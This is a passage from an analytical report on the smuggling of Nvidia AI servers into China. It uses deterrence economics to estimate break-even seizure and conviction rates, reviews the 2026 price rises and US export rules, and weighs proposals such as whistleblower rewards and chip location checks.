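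Commerce assigned some of its existing agents, three or four at a time, to guard its secretary, Howard Lutnick, which it described as a temporary response to credible threats. Former officials told CBS News for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. One said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that their superiors did nothing about it. The officials spoke anonymously, and the department did not respond to their accounts. If the accounts are accurate, hiring more agents will help less than the budget request suggests.

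The smugglers' resources have grown faster than those of BIS. The smallest order that one supplier described to Caijing was 128 servers. The December quotes imply a net profit of $1 million to $1.9 million a server, so one such order would earn more than BIS's whole enforcement budget for 2026, though an order that size would probably push the price down.

### The break-even rate for a financier

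Suppose a financier buys a B300 server for K and sells it in China for S. If agents seize it on the way, K is lost. With a chance p of seizure, the average profit is

(1 − p) × S − K

This is positive when p is below (S − K) ÷ S. In Becker's terms, the gain G is S − K and the full cost of being caught is S.

Now suppose instead that investigators discover the sale afterwards. A court takes the full proceeds, S, and adds a fine of twice the gain. The financier is left with a loss of K + 2G, and the break-even rate falls to

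G ÷ (S + 2G)

The next table gives illustrative results before freight, tax or any other cost.

| Date | Server bought for (K) | Sold for (S) | Illustrative break-even rate, server lost | Illustrative break-even rate, proceeds and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.50m | $0.56m–$0.59m | 11–15% | 9–12% |
| April 2026 | $0.55m | $1.0m | 45% | 24% |
| December 2026, listing price | $1.2m | $3.0m | 60% | 27% |
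| December 2026, trade price | $0.55m | $3.0m | 82% | 31% |

(The range for late 2025 comes from converting the same 4 million yuan at different exchange rates.)

In late 2025, an interception rate of 1 to 9 per cent was not far below the break-even rate, so a modest increase in enforcement might have made smuggling unprofitable. By December 2026, agents would have had to seize between 60 and 82 per cent of servers to make it unprofitable. The requested budget would roughly double the number of enforcement positions, but even if the interception rate also doubled, it would reach 18 per cent at most.

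The fine makes a large difference because it grows with the gain. As the Chinese price rises, the break-even rate with the fine approaches one third but never passes it. (If the server cost nothing, G would equal S and the formula would give S ÷ 3S.) Unlike seizures, a fine of that kind would rise with black-market prices, if it were reliably collected. With a detection rate of 10 to 25 per cent, smuggling would still be profitable on average in December, but the top of that range would be close to the break-even rate of 27 to 31 per cent.

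### When the fine can't be collected

At December's trade price, a financier caught after one sale would owe $3 million in forfeiture and $4.9 million in fines, or $7.9 million in all. If courts collect half of that, the illustrative break-even detection rate doubles to 62 per cent. If they collect less than the $2.45 million gain, the financier profits even if certain to be caught, not counting any prison term.

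If a financier is in China, courts may collect nothing beyond the goods that agents seize, which brings the rate back to 82 per cent. The rate is higher still if the buyer has paid a deposit and can't get it back. But if a financier has a house in California or Singapore, the state can sell it.

### Net profit below the premium

Smugglers lose part of the premium to tax, freight and middlemen. If they make a net profit of N on each server that arrives and lose only K on each one seized, they break even when the share of servers seized is N ÷ (N + K). For December, this break-even rate is an illustrative 65 to 78 per cent at the trade price and 37 to 52 per cent at the listing price. At the September contract price, it is 42 to 56 per cent, assuming a net profit of $0.4 million to $0.7 million per server.

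The quoted prices may be too high. Even if B300 servers sold for $1.5 million in December, half the asking price, the illustrative rate before other costs would still be 63 per cent.

Costs mattered more when the premium was small. If the late-2025 price included China's 13 per cent value-added tax, a seller who paid $500,000 for a server made only about $22,000 after tax, and a financier who lost more than 4 per cent of shipments would have lost money. Many sellers must have avoided the tax, bought below the usual price or sold above the reported one.

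The Keelung ring seems to have done at least one of these. If, for illustration, it paid $500,000 for each server, its alleged gain of $287,000 a server means it would break even with 36 per cent of them stopped. Taiwan's authorities stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43 per cent, so whoever owned them probably lost money overall.

### Risk aversion and repeat shipments

A financier who puts nearly all their wealth into one server won't accept the same odds as a rich financier. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to everyone. The next table applies this model to one server at December's trade price.

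| Financier's wealth | Illustrative break-even rate, server lost |
|---|---|
| $0.6m | 40% |
| $1m | 61% |
| $10m | 79% |
| Risk-neutral | 82% |

Risk aversion can halve the chance of loss that someone will accept if their wealth barely covers the price of the server, but it hardly affects a network with tens of millions of dollars. Even the cautious small investor would accept a 40 per cent chance of losing the server, several times the likely chance of losing it.

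Spreading the money over several shipments reduces the risk further. Suppose a financier buys ten servers for $5.5 million and ships them separately. If agents seize one, the other nine sell for $27 million and the profit is $21.5 million. If agents seize five, the profit is $9.5 million. The financier loses money only if agents seize at least nine.

This works only if the seizures are independent. An informer who exposes the whole route can cost the financier all ten servers, and perhaps the proceeds of earlier sales too. A tip is therefore worth more to the government than a lucky search at an airport. Grunewald told The Wire China that BIS should be able to reward people who report violations, and a bill in Congress would strengthen the incentive to do so.

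### The price of a year in prison

A broker who never owns the servers has no goods to lose, so prison is the main threat. Suppose the broker earns a fee of $1 million and faces a 5 per cent chance of conviction. Being deterred requires that

0.05 × (years in prison) × (value of a year of freedom) > $1 million

A one-year term therefore deters only someone who values a year of freedom at more than $20 million, and a five-year term only someone who values it at more than $4 million. The next table gives the same illustrative threshold for other odds.

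| Chance of conviction | One-year term | Two-year term | Five-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100m | $50m | $20m |
| 5% | $20m | $10m | $4m |
| 10% | $10m | $5m | $2m |
| 25% | $4m | $2m | $0.8m |

A threshold of $20 million is over 300 times what the median full-time worker in the United States earns in a year. The average export-control sentence is 23 months, or about two years. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught, a two-year sentence would deter only someone who valued avoiding a year in prison at more than $10 million.

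Losing the fee on conviction lowers the illustrative one-year threshold only from $20 million to $19 million, because the broker still keeps the fee 95 per cent of the time. Adding $2 million for a ruined career or deportation lowers it further, to about $17 million. If prison comes four years after the fee and the broker discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the original $20 million threshold instead rises to about $29 million.

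How repeat deals change the deterrent effect of prison depends on how the risk of conviction builds up. If each deal carries a separate 5 per cent chance of conviction, a broker who plans ten deals has a 40 per cent chance of being convicted at some point. The expected fees rise in the same proportion, to about $8 million, so the illustrative threshold for a one-year term stays at $20 million. But if the chance is 5 per cent for the whole career, regardless of the number of deals, ten fees raise the threshold to $200 million. The actual risk probably lies between these two cases, because each new deal creates some new evidence but often uses the same contacts and false paperwork.

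A $1 million fee is also more than most people in the chain earn. The middleman outside the Shenzhen hotel, who was promised $5,000 a server, would have to sell 200 servers to make that much. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors want a five-year sentence for a Super Micro manager who allegedly received a bonus of about $84,000. As an illustration, a 5 per cent chance of that sentence would deter anyone who valued a year of freedom at more than $336,000. With a 25 per cent chance, the threshold would fall to about $67,000.

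## Whether prosecutions have reduced smuggling

Prosecutions probably made Nvidia servers harder to smuggle into China in the spring of 2026, when traders began reporting shortages after the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder. But most of the year's price rise came later and also has other causes, and nobody has shown that fewer chips are reaching China. Studies of deterrence suggest that raising the chance of getting caught would discourage smugglers more than lengthening sentences. In early December Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, which could raise that chance.

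### What a higher price means

Four industry sources told Reuters in April that black-market supply had become scarce after prosecutors charged Wally Liaw in March, according to The Standard. By then the price of a B300 server in China had risen from about 4 million yuan to 7 million.

If an arrest scares off some sellers, fewer servers reach China and buyers bid up the price of the rest, so a higher price can be a sign that enforcement is working. But it also raises the remaining sellers' profit on each server, which encourages them to continue and others to join.

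The balance between the two effects depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how much buyers cut back when the price rises. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by about half a per cent. The next table applies three possible elasticities to the spring price rise, when the premium over the American price went from $90,000 to $450,000. It assumes nothing else affected demand.

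| Elasticity | Change in servers smuggled | Total premium, compared with late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −24% | 3.8 times |
| −1 | −43% | 2.9 times |
| −2 | −67% | 1.6 times |

In all three cases, smugglers bring in fewer servers but make more money. The number of servers would have had to fall by 80 per cent for the total premium to stay the same. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, 2006) similarly argues that tougher enforcement against drugs increases buyers' total spending when they don't cut back much.

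Normally, profits like these would attract newcomers until the premium only just covered the costs and the risk. But the premium is still around $2 million a server, so either the risk has become enormous or newcomers can't get hold of servers. The second seems more likely. In August, Caijing described a hotel with 40 or 50 hopeful middlemen in the lobby and one owner of B300s upstairs. Middlemen in Shenzhen risk little under American law, though, so the size of the crowd is weak evidence of how willing people in Texas are to take part. If prosecutions reduced the supply, they may have done so mainly by making suppliers more careful about their customers.

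The timing of the Super Micro case also suggests that the arrests worked by making other people more cautious. The $510 million of servers in the indictment allegedly left for China in the spring of 2025, before the B300 was on sale. Unless the scheme later moved B300s, the arrests can't have directly removed a source of them.

### Which causes fit the dates

Demand for computing in China was growing quickly at the same time. According to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard, Chinese AI models accounted for 32 per cent of the world's token usage in March 2026, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.) Three leading Chinese developers reported that their usage had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

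Uncertainty over the H200 added to the demand for B300s. Under a January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government reviews H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Yet in April Nvidia still hadn't shipped any, because Washington and Beijing disagreed about the conditions. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

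Demand alone can't explain why the price rose by 75 per cent in China between late 2025 and April but by only 10 per cent in the United States. If smugglers had been able to bring in as many servers as they liked, they would have brought in more to meet the new demand, and the two prices would have stayed closer together. Something was limiting the supply, and demand then determined how far the price rose. Enforcement and demand could therefore have raised the price together, although their dates still help to separate individual events.

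| Possible cause | Date in 2026 | Price rises it could help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| H200s approved but not shipped | From January | All |
| Growing use of Chinese AI models | From about February | All |
| Charges against Liaw | 19 March | From 4m to 7m yuan, and later ones |
| BIS guidance on Chinese firms abroad | 31 May | From June onwards |
| Nvidia's quota for cloud partners | Reported 9 November | The last few million yuan |
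| New Commerce rule | 15–19 November | The last 1m to 3m yuan at most |
| Nvidia's halt on shipments | Reported 26 November | Little, unless traders knew earlier |

The May guidance confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence for advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some of the parent companies may have turned to the black market in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) attributes June's high prices to the crackdown and a customs freeze. Servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, probably in part because buyers couldn't find or afford anything newer.

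The November rule came too late to explain most of the increase. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a B300 server already cost $2.8 million on 9 November. That is between 19 million and 21 million yuan, depending on the exchange rate, so at least 15 million of the 18 million yuan increase since late 2025 came before the rule. Traders may have expected the rule, since Nvidia had already told its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota.

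Reuters' sources linked the spring rise of 3 million yuan, a sixth of the total rise, to Liaw's arrest. Half of the total rise, about 9 million yuan, came between June and 10 October. No American chip case as large as Liaw's is known to have opened between June and September. His arrest could still have had a delayed effect, because sellers would have needed time to sell the servers they already had.

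Delivery times give no clear sign that the supply of smuggled chips has stopped. Sellers offered delivery in 8 to 12 weeks in August and in 4 to 8 weeks in September. Thanh Niên's *Chip AI Nvidia giá cao 'cắt cổ' trên thị trường chợ đen* reported a wait of several weeks or longer in December. The comparison is rough because the sellers were different and some may have had no chips to deliver.

The number of smuggled chips would be better evidence than their price. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but the main American arrests began only in August 2025. No comparable estimate for 2026 was public by early December.

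### The November rule

BIS released the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The part on renting computing power, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires an exporter to have a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

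"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 performs about 14,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, or 56,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 214 B300s, or 27 servers. Data centres that already rent out more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

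The other part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company or its subsidiary. This should make prosecutions easier. Greg Lui allegedly sent his servers first to Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit notes that those shipments didn't need a licence at the time, so the case against him depends on the servers' later journey to China. Under the new rule, an unlicensed shipment to a Malaysian trading company is a violation even if nobody can find out where the servers went next.

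The restriction on renting may increase smuggling, because renting abroad was the main legal substitute for buying a smuggled server. Since mid-November the price of renting a B300 in China has risen by nearly 10 per cent. In the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, 方 reports. These changes would be expected if Chinese customers were moving their rentals back to China and freeing capacity in the United States.

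They are also leaving servers behind. According to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, the reseller GPU Mart attributes a surge in B300 sales to the rule. A used server in Southeast Asia has already passed the manufacturer's checks, and a smuggler who buys it at a discount loses less money if customs officers seize it. Reselling it within any of the five countries may now also need a licence, but a seller willing to break the law can ignore that requirement.

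For new servers, Nvidia's own response may matter more than the rule. Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, though the halt may be temporary. On 25 November Commerce also put Megaspeed on its Entity List, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. One trader told the New York Post that supplies would run out in two or three months, after which more would be very hard to bring in, Hindustan Times reports. Sellers have a reason to predict a shortage, but this prediction will be easy to check by March.

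### What research on deterrence finds

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of real offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect on a risk-neutral offender as doubling the punishment.

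The best evidence on whether a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes from sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with local crime rates. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish and Muslim buildings around the clock. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts were about 75 per cent lower on the guarded blocks than elsewhere in the same neighbourhoods, but no lower a couple of blocks away. Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt (2011) studied central London after the bombings of July 2005, when police presence rose by about a third for six weeks. They found that 10 per cent more policing reduced crime by 3 to 4 per cent, and that the effect ended when the extra officers left.

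Longer sentences deter less crime for the money they cost. California's "three strikes" law of 1994 threatened some repeat offenders with 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had been tried twice for qualifying crimes but convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Those facing a third strike had 17 to 20 per cent fewer arrests, a small reduction for such a severe threat. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida as they turned 18, when they move to the adult courts and their expected sentences jump. The drop in offending was very small and not statistically significant.

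These results apply only partly to smuggling. Chip smugglers plan for months and can ask a lawyer about sentences, so longer sentences should deter them more than they deter a teenager stealing cars. Nagin's warning is also about sentences that are already long, while sentences for export offenses average 23 months. Raising a sentence from one year to three might deter people in a way that raising it from 20 to 25 does not.

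The reason that guards reduced car theft applies better to chip smuggling. The guards took away the opportunity to steal, mostly without arresting anyone. In the chip trade, compliance officers who put suspicious orders on hold and inspectors who notice that servers are dummies play the same role.

Research on companies supports this. *What Works?* (Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found that changes in the law and punishment on its own had little reliable effect. Regular inspections combined with advice seemed to work better, and a mixture of measures worked best. Many of the studies had weak designs, and most concerned established companies that broke rules such as those on pollution or safety. The findings therefore apply more to Super Micro or Dell than to a front company meant to last six months.

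Drug dealing is closer to chip smuggling in one way, since others can replace those who go to prison. American prisons and jails held roughly ten times as many drug offenders in the 2000s as in 1980, yet cocaine and heroin became cheaper over the same period. *Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the research and found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices. But drugs have many producers, while every B300 comes from one company and passes through a handful of server makers, so pressure on suppliers is much more likely to work for chips.

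### Whether smuggling is "a losing proposition"

After Lui's arrest in October, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", NDTV Profit reports. Its technical argument is that smuggled systems come without service or support, which matters more as the systems get larger. Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, promised to pursue offenders aggressively.

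The legal part of the claim that smuggling doesn't pay is often right for people who get arrested, but the economic part is hard to reconcile with the price. Buyers know that Nvidia won't repair a smuggled server, yet sellers still ask several times the American price for one. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the claim, because lawmakers who believe it have less reason to impose new requirements on the company's chips.

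Critics think enforcement is too weak. Caleb Withers of CNAS blames the "chronic underresourcing" of BIS and says one shipment of advanced chips can cost more than the bureau's yearly enforcement budget, according to CyberScoop. Ferreira attributes the open sale of B300s in Shenzhen partly to uneven enforcement. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue instead that Washington has knowingly protected loopholes for China to exploit. More arrests wouldn't close those loopholes, since using them isn't a crime.

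The critics have the better case about profits, but the open sale of servers in Shenzhen is weak evidence that American enforcement has failed. Buying them is legal in China, so sellers have little reason to hide even if few servers get through.

### What each proposal would change

Longer sentences raise C, the penalty on conviction. For a broker with a 5 per cent chance of conviction, raising the sentence from two years to five increases the expected penalty as much as raising the chance of conviction to 12.5 per cent with a two-year sentence. The obvious reform would be to make the guideline score rise with the value of the goods, as it does for fraud.

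Larger fines also raise C, provided that the courts can collect them. In late November a B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and traders in China were quoting about $3 million, according to Hindustan Times. A financier who sold one at that price would gain $2.45 million. If investigators detect one sale in ten and a court always takes the full proceeds, the fine would have to be about $21 million a server, nearly nine times the gain, to make smuggling unprofitable on average. Hardly any front company could pay that, but a large manufacturer could, and it would have good reason to check its customers more carefully.

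Hiring more BIS agents raises the chance of punishment. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills to station more export officers abroad and to give prosecutors more time to bring charges, according to Govly (2026). Neither is known to have become law.

Whistleblower rewards could raise p at little public expense. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in enforcement actions of more than $1 million (FDD Action, *Action Alert*, 2026). The House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed its own version without objection on 20 May (Fang, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026). National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* still described it as a proposal in early December.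 If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Rewards for informants threaten large smuggling rings most. If 25 people know about a scheme, roughly the size of the group chat in the Houston case, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22 per cent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 3 per cent, the overall chance rises to 53 per cent. But the money comes from fines collected, so an informant in a case like Applied Materials' could receive $25 million to $76 million, while one who exposed an empty shell company might get nothing.

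Location checks are the furthest advanced. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose a method such as audits or "pings", in which a chip replies to a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

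The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud customers outside the United States must adopt software that can track its processors, Eastland reports.

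Pings would have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case much harder, since a dummy server can't answer them. Audits might not have made it harder. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version the House committee approved in March calls only for "periodic" audits, which give a smuggler time to prepare if the dates are predictable. A ping can't recover a server from Shenzhen or punish its owner, but it can expose the front company before the company places another order.

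| Proposal | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences | Prison part of C | No change in the 2026 guidelines |
| Larger fines | Financial part of C | Not among the measures closest to passing |
| Longer time limit for charges | p | House committee approved a bill in April |
| More BIS agents | p | Budget request undecided in mid-November |
| Whistleblower rewards | p | Passed the Senate; no House floor vote known |
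| Location checks | p, and the useful life of a front company | Cleared for the annual defence bill; not yet law |

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, according to Eastland. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the extra restrictions will drive customers to Chinese suppliers, just as tighter export rules for American satellites once helped foreign competitors. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

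Two other measures in the package could make smuggling more profitable. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips like the B300 to China for at least 18 months and restrict renting chips abroad, while the Match Act would limit the equipment that Chinese chipmakers can buy. If these measures work, Chinese companies will have fewer alternatives to smuggled Nvidia servers and may pay more for them. Location checks would then have to deter smugglers who could earn more than they do now.
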